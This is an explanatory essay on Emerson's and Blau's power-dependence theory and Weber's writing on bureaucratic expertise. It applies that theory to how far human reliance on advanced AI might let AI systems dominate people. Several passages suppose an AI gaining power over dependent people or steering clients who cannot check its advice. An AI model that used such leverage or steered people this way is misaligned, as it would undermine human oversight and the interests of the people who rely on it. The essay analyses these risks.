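# Power-Dependence Theory: When Mutual Need Keeps Experts, and Advanced AI, from Dominating

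## Needing an expert and being ruled by one

Power-dependence theory is a sociological theory that A's power over B comes from B's dependence on A. The more B wants something that A supplies, and the harder it would be for B to get it elsewhere, the more A can ask in return. The sociologist Richard Emerson set out the theory in his article *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), and Peter Blau's *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964) reworked it as part of a larger theory of how everyday dealings between people build up into social structure. Emerson meant it to cover lenders and house builders, children and their playmates, and nations and their treaties. It also bears on the old worry that people who cannot manage without experts will end up taking orders from them, and on a newer form of that worry in which the expert is an AI system.

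A firm of forty people might run its orders, stock and payroll on software that one systems engineer wrote and nobody else understands. If she walked out, the firm would lose weeks of business and might not recover. Her manager could not do her job and cannot really tell whether she is doing it well. Still, the manager decides what she works on and turns down her holiday dates in the busy season. When the manager tells her to drop a project she enjoys and fix the invoices, she grumbles but does it.

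An expert, in this sense, is someone with knowledge or skill that others rely on and cannot easily supply or check themselves. The firm's reliance on the engineer is what Emerson called dependence. It rises with how much a party wants what the other supplies, which he called "motivational investment," and falls as the same thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. The time, effort or money needed to use an alternative also matters. A replacement who would need six months to learn the system does little to reduce the firm's dependence on its current engineer.

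Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in another, so the engineer may have a great deal of power over the firm without using it or knowing that she has it. Her power may also extend beyond the subject of the firm's dependence. Emerson pointed out that someone who needs another person's love and respect may follow that person into crime. Similarly, a firm that needs its engineer's code may give way on her hours or on whom it hires. Power also belongs to a particular relation. The payroll system gives the engineer power over the firm but not over her landlord, who does not care about it. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, had similarly defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, but he left open where that probability comes from, whereas Emerson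 attributed it to the other side's dependence.

Authority is narrower than power. For Weber, it exists where one party issues commands and a given group will probably obey them as commands. A bank with enough bargaining strength to dictate terms to its rivals has power over them, but it gains authority only when its managers give the rivals orders, supervise the results, and can expect obedience whatever the orders say. An employer has authority over a worker even though the worker signed the contract freely. Emerson described authority as power that a group attaches to a role and, in doing so, limits. His example was a university dean, who can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but the same faculty would oppose an order to polish the dean's car.

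The manager has authority over the engineer, who has power over the firm, but this distinction does not explain why she keeps obeying someone who would be in serious trouble if she stopped. A good part of the explanation is probably reciprocal need, meaning that the supplier also needs something the dependent party has. The engineer has rent to pay and wants a decent reference, and much of her knowledge is specific to this one system and worth little to other employers.

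The size of the firm matters here, as Blau noticed. A small employer may need a single employee about as much as the employee needs the job, and this can cancel the employer's power. A large employer depends on a workforce whose comings and goings it can plan for, and so keeps its power over each member of it, at least until they act together. (Blau used "power" for what remains on one side after one subtracts the other side's hold. Emerson called that remainder a power advantage, and held that two parties who need each other equally still have power, in both directions. His usage suits the engineer better, since she and the firm can each have a strong hold on the other.)

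### Weber on officials and slaves

Weber had worked on the general form of this problem half a century before Emerson, with civil servants in place of the engineer. He discusses it in the chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, the unfinished book that his widow published. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, date the chapter to between 1910 and 1914 and note that he never revised it. Two remarks close together in the chapter seem to conflict.

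In the English edition of *Economy and Society*, Weber (1968) argues that whoever formally commands a trained administration is an amateur beside it, "a dilettante facing the expert". He meant this of every kind of political master, including a hereditary king, an elected president, a parliament that can vote ministers out, and a whole people with the right to hold referendums. He thought the absolute monarch was in a sense the worst placed, because the officials were his only source of information. By Weber's account, when Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials took them for the passing ideas of an amateur and ignored them. Officials also deliberately increase this advantage in knowledge by keeping what they know and intend secret, and Weber wrote that a bureaucracy prefers a parliament that knows little.

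The other remark, slightly earlier in the chapter, concerns indispensability. Modern states could not do without their millions of officials, and industry could not do without its workers. Some in the labour movement took the workers' indispensability as a measure of their political strength. Weber answered that if indispensability decided who held power, slaves ought to have held it wherever an economy ran on slave labour and free men thought work beneath them, but they did not. In the older translation, *From Max Weber* (Weber, 1946), the slaves are "at least as indispensable" as the officials and workers of his own day, where the 1968 version has "equally", but the argument is the same.

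The 1968 edition prints this passage under the heading "The political irrelevance of functional indispensability". The heading is absent from the 1946 translation, and it overstates the text. The example of the slaves shows that a group can be both necessary and powerless, so necessity alone does not establish power, though it might still help a group gain it. Weber left open whether the power of officials was growing along with their numbers, and said that each historical case would have to be examined.

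Slaves, workers and officials are indispensable as a group. An owner who needed slaves could usually do without any particular one, and also kept all of them by force. The engineer is indispensable as an individual, which is a stronger position, so the counterexample does not directly apply.

The two remarks are compatible, then, because a king can dismiss any official he likes and still fail to get serfdom abolished. Superior knowledge seems to affect mainly how much of an order is carried out, rather than who gives it. Weber's strongest claim, that the power of a fully developed bureaucracy is normally "overtowering", also calls for caution. Sager and Rosser stress that his bureaucracy is an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided construct to compare with real cases. He illustrates the claim with Prussian and Russian stories, but he did not try to count the occasions on which the officials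 lost.

### What else decides who commands

Weber suggested several reasons why rulers could keep control of experts they needed. Modern monarchs had a firmer hold on their officials than feudal rulers had, he thought, because ambitious candidates for promotion were always ready to replace an inconvenient one. Officials without private wealth could not risk losing their posts, so rulers gained by recruiting from families that had no property. Rulers also had their experts check one another in councils, which was cumbersome but gave the amateur ruler some independent understanding of what he was deciding. A constitutional king often had more influence over the administration than an absolute one because he could draw on public criticism of it.

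Masters can be replaced too. Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, but when he resigned, he was surprised that they kept working as though some minor figure had left. Weber added that an invading army need only replace the top officials, and the rest will go on administering the country for it.

Most of these suggestions depend on two quantities: how easily the master could find the same knowledge elsewhere, and how badly the official needs the post. Weber did not combine them into a single scheme, and he also gave weight to belief in legitimacy. He wrote that the arrangement tends to be unstable when only material interest ties a staff to its chief, and that people normally obey partly because they think the person giving orders is entitled to give them. The engineer very likely thinks setting priorities is the manager's job. But Weber allowed that people also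 submit out of weakness, when they see no acceptable alternative, so legitimacy cannot be the whole answer either.

### The origin of social exchange theory

The missing scheme came out of research that began with the study of gifts. *Social Exchange Theory*, an encyclopedia article, traces the theory partly to the anthropologists Bronisław Malinowski and Marcel Mauss, who wrote in the 1920s about societies in which people give presents and must in time repay them. It also credits George Homans with bringing the idea into mainstream sociology. His essay *Social Behavior as Exchange* (1958) proposed that people's dealings with one another are exchanges of goods, including immaterial ones such as approval and prestige. In Homans's account, people who give a lot try to get a lot back, and anyone who receives a lot comes under pressure to give.

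Homans closed with an example from Blau's study of sixteen agents in a federal law-enforcement agency, who investigated firms and wrote reports that might lead to legal action. Agents unsure about the regulations were supposed to ask their supervisor, but they disliked doing so because the supervisor also rated their competence. They asked more competent colleagues instead, which the rules forbade but the supervisor usually overlooked. These colleagues gained respect but lost working time. Each further consultation added less to their prestige and interrupted their own work more, while each further request lowered the asker's self-confidence and standing. Weaker agents therefore tended to consult colleagues of roughly their own ability, whose advice was worse but whom they could help in return.

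The weaker agents needed the experts' help, and the experts wanted prestige, which their colleagues could give or withhold. The experts gained it by helping, but the supervisor remained in charge. One or two of the ablest agents, however, refused to help anyone. Their colleagues liked them little for it, but they evidently accepted that, so the others had nothing to offer them. Sixteen people in one office are thin evidence, and Homans said he knew of almost no other study that traced such a process in detail. Still, the refusals point to a weakness in any arrangement that relies on mutual need, since it can restrain only experts who need something from the others.

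Emerson and Blau turned this picture of trade into a theory of power. Blau starts with a case where someone regularly supplies a service that others need and cannot readily get elsewhere, and the others have nothing the supplier wants as much. They can still offer compliance, so they obey for fear that the service will stop. If they do have something the supplier needs, each side depends on the other and the supplier has less claim on their obedience. On this view, answering Weber's question about who commands requires looking at both sides' needs. Emerson's measure allows that comparison by setting each side's power equal to the other side's dependence on it.

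Emerson and Blau also help explain the case of the slaves. Emerson asked whether people value a physicist above a plumber, or a baseball pitcher above a centre fielder, because the work matters more or because good physicists and pitchers are harder to find. He thought scarcity was decisive. If so, a worker who is easy to replace gains little from being necessary. Blau limited social exchange to voluntary acts that people do for the return they expect, which excludes handing over money at gunpoint. Slavery is mostly excluded too, because the owner took by force what he would otherwise have had to bargain for.

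### The same question about AI

Suppose AI systems become far better than people at most kinds of work, and people rely on them for medicine, engineering, administration and much of the advice they use to judge everything else. Both parts of human dependence would then be high, because people would badly want what AI supplies and no human alternative would come close. The gap between the dilettante and the expert would be wider than any Weber had in mind, and a ruler who tried the old remedy of asking a second expert might have to ask another AI.

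The slave argument implies that people's need for AI would not by itself put AI in command of them, which is mildly reassuring. But it also implies that an AI's need for people would not by itself make them safe or free, since slave owners needed their slaves.

If people come to rely on AI for nearly everything, much therefore depends on what the AI would need, from whom, and how else it could get it. The engineer obeys partly because she needs her salary, and Weber's propertyless official obeyed partly because he could not afford to lose his post. An AI system has no rent to pay or pension to wait for. But it runs on electricity and machines that people currently supply, and its makers may have given it aims that it cannot achieve without people. Either of these could change, and either might give only a few people power over the AI.

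## Emerson's measure of power as the other side's dependence

Emerson's 1962 article offered a way to measure how much two parties need from each other. He began by criticising sociologists who identified a town's powerful people, ranked them, and called the ranking the town's power structure. He thought this was a mistake, because someone who dominates one neighbour may give way to another. Power can even run in a circle, which no ranking can represent. For example, a building inspector can delay a builder's work, the builder can sack his foreman, and the foreman may also be the inspector's landlord.

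So calling someone powerful means little unless we say over whom. Emerson also left personal traits, skills and possessions out of the theory, since wealth or charm may matter a great deal in one relation and not at all in another. His "actors" could be people or groups, so the same terms apply to a patient and her doctor or a government and its engineers. Sociologists of exchange have largely kept this approach. Hasenour and Harrell, in *Exchange and Power*, still treat power as a feature of relations that comes from patterns of dependence.

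Emerson wrote Dab for the dependence of A on B, and Pab for the power of A over B. Motivational investment does not create dependence without a shortage of alternatives, since someone may want bread every day and still depend on no particular baker in a town that has forty. The premise of the theory is a pair of equations:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

The letters swap places because A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Power is about resistance, while dependence is about wants and alternatives. The equation is therefore more than a definition, since someone could in principle measure the two separately and find that they did not match. Power is hard to measure, though, because it shows only when A demands something that B would rather not do.

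Emerson thought that dependence, broadly understood, covered most forms of power and perhaps all of them. That seems a stretch for threats. In a sense a hostage depends on the gunman for his life, but the gunman created that need. Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, allowed that a single theory might cover both dependence and threats, but kept them separate in his own work. Punishment can destroy things that were never part of the bargain, whereas withholding a benefit makes the other side go without it.

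### Power in both directions

If a dairy farmer relies on the only vet in the valley, his dependence on her might be 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, while hers on him might be 3 because she has plenty of other farms to visit. Her power over him is then 8 and his over her is 3, which gives her a power advantage of 5. Emerson also defined the cohesion of a relation as the average of the two dependences, which is 5.5 here. Later writers usually call this mutual or joint dependence, and some use the sum instead of the average, which doesn't affect comparisons between relations.

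Each row below the starting point changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Situation | Farmer's dependence (vet's power) | Vet's dependence (farmer's power) | Vet's power advantage | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| The farmer moves partly into crops and cares less about the herd | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| A second vet opens a practice nearby | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
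| The vet begins a study that she badly wants to finish on this herd | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Other farms in the valley close | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 |

On Emerson's definitions, an expert who comes to need her client keeps her power over him, but he gains power over her. When the vet begins her study, the farmer still has sick cows and nobody else to call, so her power over him stays at 8. Her advantage shrinks to 2 because he now has more power over her. The arrival of a second vet also reduces her advantage to 2, but it does so by reducing her power over him, and neither of them can then push the other very far.

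Lawler, who used a similar 1-to-10 illustration, traced the point to the equations. Each party's power rests on the other's dependence, not on its own, so the two are not dividing a fixed amount of power. A union can build up its strike fund while management builds up inventory to sit out a strike, and then each can hurt the other more than before. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily get car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors.

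Emerson compared two casual friends with Richard Loeb and Nathan Leopold, accomplices in a 1924 murder. Both relations might be balanced, with neither party dominant, but Loeb and Leopold had a profound hold on each other, and Emerson suggested that one might even say the relation controlled them both. Gulati and Sytch (2007) note that a power advantage and mutual dependence can grow at the same time, and find it puzzling that most later researchers studied only the advantage.

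The loose way of speaking may come partly from Blau's narrower use of "power". His usage helps when asking who will usually give way, but under it the power between Loeb and Leopold is zero, the same as between two people who have barely met.

The farmer's ability to shut the vet out of his herd doesn't reduce the harm she can do him by staying away, though it may make her less willing to do it. One could reasonably object that shutting her out may be a form of resistance, and that she can now overcome less of it than before. If she threatened to stop visiting, for example, he could threaten to end the study, and she might back down. This objection confuses three things that Lawler separates: what a party is capable of, whether it uses that capability, and what it gets by doing so. Emerson's equations can't be used to work out how the standoff would end.

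The scores are invented, and one point of the farmer's need may not equal one point of the vet's. Emerson said he could specify only the directions, with dependence rising with motivational investment and falling with availability. He called these relations "directly proportional" and "inversely proportional", but said in the same passage that the exact function was an empirical question, so doubling the farmer's desire for healthy cows would not necessarily double his dependence.

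Emerson chose subtraction without arguing for it. The choice hardly matters for the changes in the table, because only one side's dependence moves each time and any sensible scale would show the vet's advantage shrinking. It matters a good deal when both sides change. If one party's dependence rises from 4 to 8 and the other's from 2 to 5, subtraction shows the stronger party's advantage growing from 2 to 3. Lawler also measured relative power as one party's share of the total, and on that measure the stronger party slips from 67 per cent to 62.

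### Cost reduction and the four balancing operations

Emerson expected that people with a power advantage would eventually discover its extent. In his dated example, a girl badly wants to date, and a young man takes her out occasionally while seeing other girls. When he makes sexual advances that go against her upbringing, she can revise her moral views until the demand bothers her less, or she can lose interest in dating and think about a career. Emerson called the change in her moral views cost reduction. It makes one demand less painful but leaves her just as vulnerable to the next. Losing interest in dating reduces her dependence on the young man, and therefore his power over her.

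The vet might insist that the farmer keep his records in her software. He complains, learns to use it, and a year later tells his neighbours that he could not farm without it. He no longer resists that demand, but she is still the only vet he can call.

Cost reduction and withdrawal can be hard to tell apart, since both involve a change in what someone values. In cost reduction, people stop minding the demand, while in withdrawal they stop wanting what the stronger party supplies. Emerson used the same case for both. He suggested that the "mark of oppression", the submissive character said to form in people of low caste, might involve a painless loss of freedom as well as lowered ambitions. He also wrote that cost reduction happens between equals, and thought it partly explained how Loeb and Leopold had grown so close.

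A balancing operation changes the dependence itself. There are exactly four kinds, because an operation can lower the weaker party's dependence or raise the stronger party's, and two factors determine each party's dependence. In theory, people who depend on an AI system could use the same four.

Emerson illustrated his measure of power with an example about children. Alan and Ben (he called them A and B) have only each other to play with, and they take turns choosing the game. Then Carl moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know Alan but not Ben. Alan now has two playmates, while Ben still has one. Even if none of them understands why, Ben starts to agree with Alan more often, and Alan comes to expect it.

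Ben may lose some of his interest in playing with other children. Emerson called this withdrawal, and presumed it would happen if circumstances blocked the other three operations.

Ben could also extend the network by looking for other playmates. If he and Carl make friends, each of the three has two playmates and all three relations are balanced again. If instead Ben finds Dan and Carl finds Ed, they form a longer chain in which some pairs are balanced but the network as a whole is not. Borrowers who face a single lender are in Ben's position and would welcome a new lender to town for the same reason.

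A coalition between Ben and Carl can look much like a friendship, but it makes Alan more dependent on them instead of making them less dependent on him. They deal with him as one, so he can no longer turn to Carl when Ben refuses. This raises their power over him and leaves his power over them unchanged. Emerson gave the organisation of labour as an example, and added that the members must be able to enjoy jointly whatever the stronger party supplies. But coalitions do not always help the weak. According to *Social Exchange Theory*, he later considered coalitions among the powerful, and those in which a powerful party joins some of the weak against the others.

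Finally, Ben can make Alan want his company more, for instance by admiring him. Emerson called this giving status, which could take the form of money, praise or prestige. Prestige is especially useful because many people value it highly and it is easy to give.

Real cases do not always fit under one heading. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, describe research assistants who take a year or two to train, after which their employer constantly fears that they will leave. Jaquette files this under the stronger party's growing investment in the relation, although much of the fear surely comes from how hard a trained assistant is to replace. Emerson recognized this difficulty, at least for groups, writing in a footnote that what a group regards as important today grows out of what it found scarce in the past.

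### Status in a group of five

Of the four, Emerson used giving status to explain why groups have hierarchies. He treated a group as a single actor that depends on each member to some degree. He assumed that a member's status reflects how much the group depends on that member, that members the group values highly could also do well in other groups, and that everyone starts out wanting what the group offers equally strongly. It follows that the most valued members depend on the group least, because they have the best alternatives. He illustrated this with made-up figures for five members.

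| Member | Group's dependence on the member | Member's dependence on the group at first | After the group gives status | After the least valued members withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

At first A has a power advantage of 4 over the group, and the group has an advantage of 4 over E. The group's position is precarious because the people it would miss most are also the most likely to leave. So it gives A and B deference, titles or extra pay, which they come to value and would lose by leaving. A's dependence on the group rises to 5 and B's to 4, and the group can now make demands on them. A hospital may be doing something similar when it makes its best surgeon head of department, since it still needs her just as much but she now has a position to lose.

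D and E can restore balance on their side by caring less about the group, which lowers their dependence to 2 and 1. Emerson expected this last stage only where few people join or leave. If newcomers keep arriving at the bottom, the group may stay in the middle stage indefinitely, with its junior members striving for status.

In that middle stage, the members at the top and bottom depend on the group most and those in between depend on it least, so both extremes should conform more than the middle. Emerson reported finding this pattern in experiments on groups with turnover, though he listed the results at the end of the article without describing his methods. He also reported that acceptance by other groups generally made people conform less, as one would expect, but that, more surprisingly, highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too. He reasoned that a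 group saves its special rewards for valued members who might otherwise leave, which gives it power over them.

The figures also show that power can be balanced whether mutual dependence is strong or weak. At the start, the average of the two dependences is 3 for every member. At the end, nobody has a power advantage, but the average ranges from 5 for A down to 1 for E. A and the group depend heavily on each other, while E has escaped the group's power mainly by giving up on most of what the group had to offer.

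### Whether imbalance corrects itself

Emerson cautiously suggested that an unbalanced relation generally "is unstable for it encourages the use of power", which sets off cost reduction and balancing operations. But his account of cost reduction implies that an unbalanced relation can also last. Cost reduction relieves the strain without changing the imbalance, and he thought it tended to make relations deeper and more stable. He also expected Alan and Ben to form self-images that would help sustain the pattern.

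Lawler sets out two ways in which the gap could close. The weaker party may act, by finding alternatives or joining with others. Or the stronger party may take so much that the relation is no longer worth a great deal to the other side. Blau had made the second point about employers: cutting the pay of workers who badly need their jobs makes other jobs look better and so weakens the employer's hold. (He also complained that the attention to balancing operations distracted from the question of how imbalances arise.)

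This second route to balance offers little comfort. If the vet keeps raising her fees, the farmer will eventually be almost as well off losing the odd cow as calling her. He then depends on her very little, and the two may well be close to balance, but only because she has taken most of what her help was worth to him.

The weaker party also cannot always act to reduce its dependence. A firm can end its dependence on a supplier by buying it, but Casciaro and Piskorski, who studied mergers between American industries from 1985 to 2000, found that mutual dependence encouraged mergers while power imbalance hindered them. The stronger party might do better to give up some of its advantage voluntarily. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that when two parties need each other a great deal, a large power advantage can leave even the stronger one worse off, because it gets a bigger share of a much smaller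 gain. But the stronger party would first have to notice the lost trade, which is harder to see than its bigger share.

Jaquette gives an example in which other people kept the imbalance in place. Under the Jim Crow laws, Black workers on a Florida-style orange plantation found it hard to own land or earn a living in other occupations, so the owner could pay them very little. With better alternatives, they could have left, or the owner would have had to raise wages to keep them. Jaquette objects more broadly that looking only at the relation between two actors misses the power that goes with categories such as race and sex, and reports that career advice drawn from the theory turned out badly for people who were not white men.

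Emerson could answer part of this, because he held that what happens within one relation depends on the whole network around it. That network includes the legislators who wrote the laws and the voters they answered to. But then strain between the workers and the owner, even when it became hard to bear, was not enough to improve the workers' position. They also needed some power over the people who had closed off their alternatives, and the same laws had restricted the workers' part in politics.

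## Blau's four ways to avoid submitting to a supplier

The plantation owner could pay so little because the law had closed off his workers' other ways of earning a living. Blau built his account of power around such alternatives. People who need a service can offer the supplier something in return, get the service elsewhere, take it by force, or resign themselves to doing without it. If they can do none of these, they must comply with the supplier's wishes, because the supplier can withhold further help if they don't.

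A farmer who relies on the only vet in his valley could let her study his herd in return for her services, pay a vet from the next valley to drive over, or sell the cows and grow barley. He can't realistically force her to treat the cows. If the other three options fail and she wants him to keep his records in her software, he will do so.

Each way out requires something of the client, and a supplier who wants power has to block it.

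| What the client can do | What makes it possible | What the supplier must do to keep power |
|---|---|---|
| Offer something in return | Resources that the supplier wants | Stay indifferent to what clients can offer |
| Go elsewhere | Other suppliers | Monopolise the service |
| Take the service by force | Strength, often in numbers | Uphold law and order, and discourage clients from combining |
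| Do without | Ideals that make the service matter less | Promote values that make people want it |

Emerson's weaker parties could also give status, find new partners or lose interest, so Blau's main addition was force. For Emerson, a coalition worked by leaving the stronger party with nobody else to deal with, whereas Blau mentioned coalitions mainly as a way for weak people to become strong enough to enforce demands. He recognised that unions do both, since they can withhold labour or occupy a factory. A labour party that wins an election can also use the power of the state. In his view, this is why people whose power rests on wealth support law and order, which keeps strikers from occupying factories, but resist political control of the economy, which could let parliament set wages.

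Blau thought that ideologies that help people do without what one supplier offers commonly make them more dependent on another. A revolutionary movement, for example, can teach its followers to care less about money, which weakens their employers' hold on them. But the followers now want the movement to succeed, and this gives its leaders power over them.

### How a supplier stays indifferent

Clients cannot bargain with a supplier who wants nothing they have. Blau described several ways a supplier can stay independent of its clients. It can keep clients from obtaining vital resources, get what it needs from outsiders, or make clients compete to provide it. A gang leader, for example, avoids borrowing money from followers who are richer than he is. Employers who oppose unions keep workers competing for jobs.

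Asking for things is risky for the same reason. When a leader has to remind followers what they owe him, he shows them that he needs their services, and the relationship begins to look like a trade between equals. Blau thought very powerful people seldom face this problem, because their followers try to guess what they want and do it unasked.

Even an indifferent supplier must want something from people, however. If it had no use for them, it would have no use for their obedience, which they could withhold. Blau's example is a large employer, which needs people in general but can be indifferent to each of them. A firm with several thousand employees can't tell whether a particular one will quit this year, but it can predict fairly accurately from past experience what proportion will, and count the cost of replacing them as an ordinary expense. The forecast fails if employees agree to walk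 out together, because it assumes that they will leave a few at a time.

### Dependence as the gap to the second-best option

Blau also proposed a more practical measure of dependence than a score from 1 to 10. He compared the value of what the supplier provides with the value of the client's second-best alternative. The larger the difference, the more the client depends on the supplier.

Suppose the farmer clears £40,000 a year when the local vet looks after his herd, but would clear only £28,000 with the vet from the next valley, who often arrives too late. His dependence on the local vet is then worth £12,000 a year. If he cares only about money, he will put up with demands that cost him less than that rather than switch. The figure combines the two things that Emerson listed separately. It shrinks if the farmer keeps fewer cows, since he then has less to lose from a late visit, or if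 a better vet opens a practice in the next valley, which raises the £28,000.

By this measure, generosity creates dependence. If the vet takes £2,000 off her annual bill, the gap grows to £14,000 and the farmer has more reason to keep her happy. Blau's examples were a job that pays more than the market rate and goods that an acquaintance sells at wholesale prices. People could protect their independence by accepting no more than they could get elsewhere, but he admitted that this is often hard.

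A gap gives the supplier power only once the client has something to lose. An employer across town can only tempt someone with a much better job, but their current employer can take away the salary they live on. Blau therefore tied power to the threat of loss. On his definition, threatening to take $100 from someone if they refuse to do a job is an exercise of power, but offering them $100 to do it is not, even though doing the job leaves them $100 better off than refusing in both cases.

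He saw that regular rewards blur this line. Workers come to count on their wages, so losing them feels like a punishment. Some cases remain unclear, such as a Christmas bonus that the employer regards as a gift and the staff regard as part of their pay. Blau thought researchers would have to choose between the employer's intention and the workers' expectations based on the purpose of their study. The general point also seems right for long-term reliance on experts, where help that began as an extra can become something the client cannot do without, without either side deciding that it should.

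The gap is easy to measure only when money is at stake. Blau emphasised that favours, approval and advice have no exact price, even for the people who exchange them. The farmer could say roughly how much a good vet is worth to him, but would struggle to put a value on her friendship.

### Whether equal needs cancel out

Blau's net power differs from Emerson's two-way power when both sides have a lot to lose. Blau, who counted punishments as well as withheld rewards, wrote that mutual influence of equal strength indicates "lack of power", but Emerson denied this.

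Suppose that most of the other farms in the valley have closed, and the vet would now be £12,000 a year worse off without the farmer, just as the farmer would be without the vet. By Blau's definition neither has power over the other, while by Emerson's each has a good deal.

Blau's version seems reasonable as a description of an ordinary week. The vet comes out on Sundays when the farmer asks, and the farmer has the cows penned by dawn when the vet asks. Neither could keep making demands of the other without getting some back, and an observer would probably say they were doing each other favours.

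Then a racing stable opens nearby and offers the vet as much work as she can take, at the same rates. Losing the farmer would now cost her nothing. By Blau's definition, she has gained power over him that she did not have the week before. Yet the farmer needs her no more than he did. His cows are just as healthy, the next vet is just as far away, and he would still lose £12,000 without her. Emerson's account fits this better, because the vet already had power over the farmer and the only change is that he has lost his power over her.

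This is partly a dispute about a word, because anyone who knows both gaps can work out both Blau's net power and Emerson's two separate powers. But someone who records only a difference of zero cannot tell whether each side would lose £12,000 or £50, and the farmer's prospects if the stable opens are very different in the two cases. Emerson's usage is therefore the better guide to how badly things could go if one side stops needing the other, which is the main worry for anyone who is safe only because an expert, human or AI, still needs them. The farmer lost his protection without any change on his own farm, so watching his own dependence would not have warned him.

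### Force and Weber's slaves

Force helps explain why Weber's indispensable slaves had little power. In Blau's terms, the owners were the clients, because they needed the slaves' labour. If the owners could not have forced them to work, they would have had to offer wages, find other workers or get by with less, and the slaves could have asked for a great deal.

Blau's table of strategies shows the same thing from the supplier's side. Being indispensable may well give suppliers power, but only if something stops their clients from taking the service by force. Shopkeepers rely on the police for this, and wage workers rely on laws that forbid employers to lock them in the factory and whip them. The law gave slaves no such protection and helped their owners recover those who ran away.

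Slave owners still needed their slaves. Blau regarded force as a perfect defence against someone else's power, since killing or imprisoning an opponent removes the threat. But he thought it an imperfect way of getting people to do things, because they can choose even death over compliance. An owner who killed a slave also lost the slave's labour. Force also spoils some things people want from each other, such as Blau's examples of love and approval, which lose their value when given under duress.

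Expert judgement is probably harder to compel than field labour and easier to compel than love. An overseer can count the sacks of cotton at the end of the day. Someone standing over the engineer from the forty-person firm could make sure that she was typing, but not that she was fixing the payroll system. This difficulty may partly explain why Prussian officials could bury a royal decree even though the king could have imprisoned any of them. But the difficulty of checking skilled work does not always prevent people from compelling it. Wealthy Romans owned slaves who worked as doctors and accountants.

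### Advice in a federal agency

Blau had seen a much milder struggle over expertise in his study of sixteen agents in a federal law-enforcement agency, the case Homans used to illustrate social exchange. Nobody there could use force, and an agent who did without advice risked a bad report, so the agents' main choices were whom to ask and what to give in return.

According to Homans, Blau had the supervisor rate the agents' competence and the agents rate one another. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, and only a few agents were rated highly competent. Most of these were willing to give up working time to help, and one agent admitted to enjoying it: "It's flattering, I suppose, if you feel that others come to you for advice."

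In his 1964 book, Blau analysed this kind of consultation with tools from economics. He compared compliance to money because someone whose colleagues will do as he asks can get many different things from them, although compliance is much harder to spend. He began with two colleagues who can deal only with each other, an expert who can give advice and a less able worker who can offer deference in return. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly. The two can keep adjusting the amounts of advice and deference as long as some change would benefit both. Eventually they reach a point where any further change that helps one hurts the other.

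There are many such points, some better for the expert and some for the colleague, and the model does not determine which one they will reach. Blau thought this depended on bargaining strength. Workers who hide how badly they need help get it for less deference. So do those known to consult the supervisor now and then, while those afraid to do so may have to show more. Once several experts and several askers can deal with one another, competition narrows the range, and the group settles on a roughly standard amount of deference for help.

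Experts also have a reason to spread their help among colleagues, since high standing in a group requires recognition from many of its members. In the federal agency, the most capable agents dealt with a large number of colleagues, but no single colleague consulted them very often.

Agents stopped asking experts for help before they ran out of questions. As an invented example, suppose an expert's answer to an agent's third question of the week is still worth 9 to the agent, but she would lose 10 in pride and standing by asking. An equally puzzled colleague's answer might be worth only 6, but if she spends only 2 in time helping him with a question of his own, she is better off asking him. She may also enjoy being asked. Blau added that people often prefer a friendly colleague to a better expert they hardly know, because the friend is easier to approach.

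Blau used anxiety to explain why even two workers of equal ability could give each other better advice than they could give themselves. Supervisors judged the workers on their decisions, and worrying about this clouded the workers' judgement of their own cases but not of a colleague's.

These partnerships weakened the experts' position much as a second vet would weaken the first one's. They also left the experts more time for the hardest problems. Blau reasoned that experts' power over a group depends heavily on whether its members have alternatives to the experts' help. If a manager transfers two or three experts out of a group whose work is fairly simple, the others will mostly ask fewer questions. If the work is difficult and they have no other source of help, they will keep asking and have to defer more to the experts who remain.

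He offered these as hypotheses for others to test, but he had some relevant evidence from another setting. He and the sociologist Richard Scott had studied caseworkers in a public welfare agency, in twelve groups of about five people. The groups with the heaviest loads of new cases relied more on mutual consultation. Caseworkers with many new cases consulted colleagues more than those with few in groups where such partnerships were common, but less in groups where partnerships were rare, even though the busy caseworkers presumably had more to ask about. It seems that the experts had too little time to help everyone, and that peers made up for some of the shortage. Still, these are correlations among a few dozen people, and busy groups may have differed from quiet ones in other ways.

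Blau himself came to distrust the step from such groups to whole societies. Calhoun and Scott explain in *Introduction*, an essay on his career, that he borrowed from economics to show how the supply of recognised expertise in a group affects whether its members seek or give advice. But by his 1974 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, he had explicitly rejected his earlier view that a theory of large-scale social structure should rest on exchanges between individuals.

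The agency study is also weaker evidence about obedience than about respect. The remarks Homans quotes from it concern prestige, lost time and the embarrassment of asking, and none describes an expert giving orders. Blau argued that respect loses its value as people keep giving it, so that in the long run they have to defer to the expert's wishes in return for help. This is a plausible prediction, but the quoted remarks don't show it happening.

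Blau insisted that taking advice is different from obeying orders, and criticised Homans for treating both as control over someone's behaviour. People who benefit from good advice become obligated to the adviser, and they meet that obligation by following the adviser's orders. Blau did not think an adviser could cheat by recommending whatever suited himself, because the advice would be poor and people would soon ignore it.

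That assumption was fair for agents who could judge one another's competence about as well as their supervisor could, but it is a poor one for Weber's amateur ruler or anyone else who cannot tell good advice from bad. An expert could steer such clients without giving orders. Even clients with another supplier and plenty to bargain with might never use either, because they would not know that anything was wrong.

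## Which experts gain power inside organisations, and what limits them

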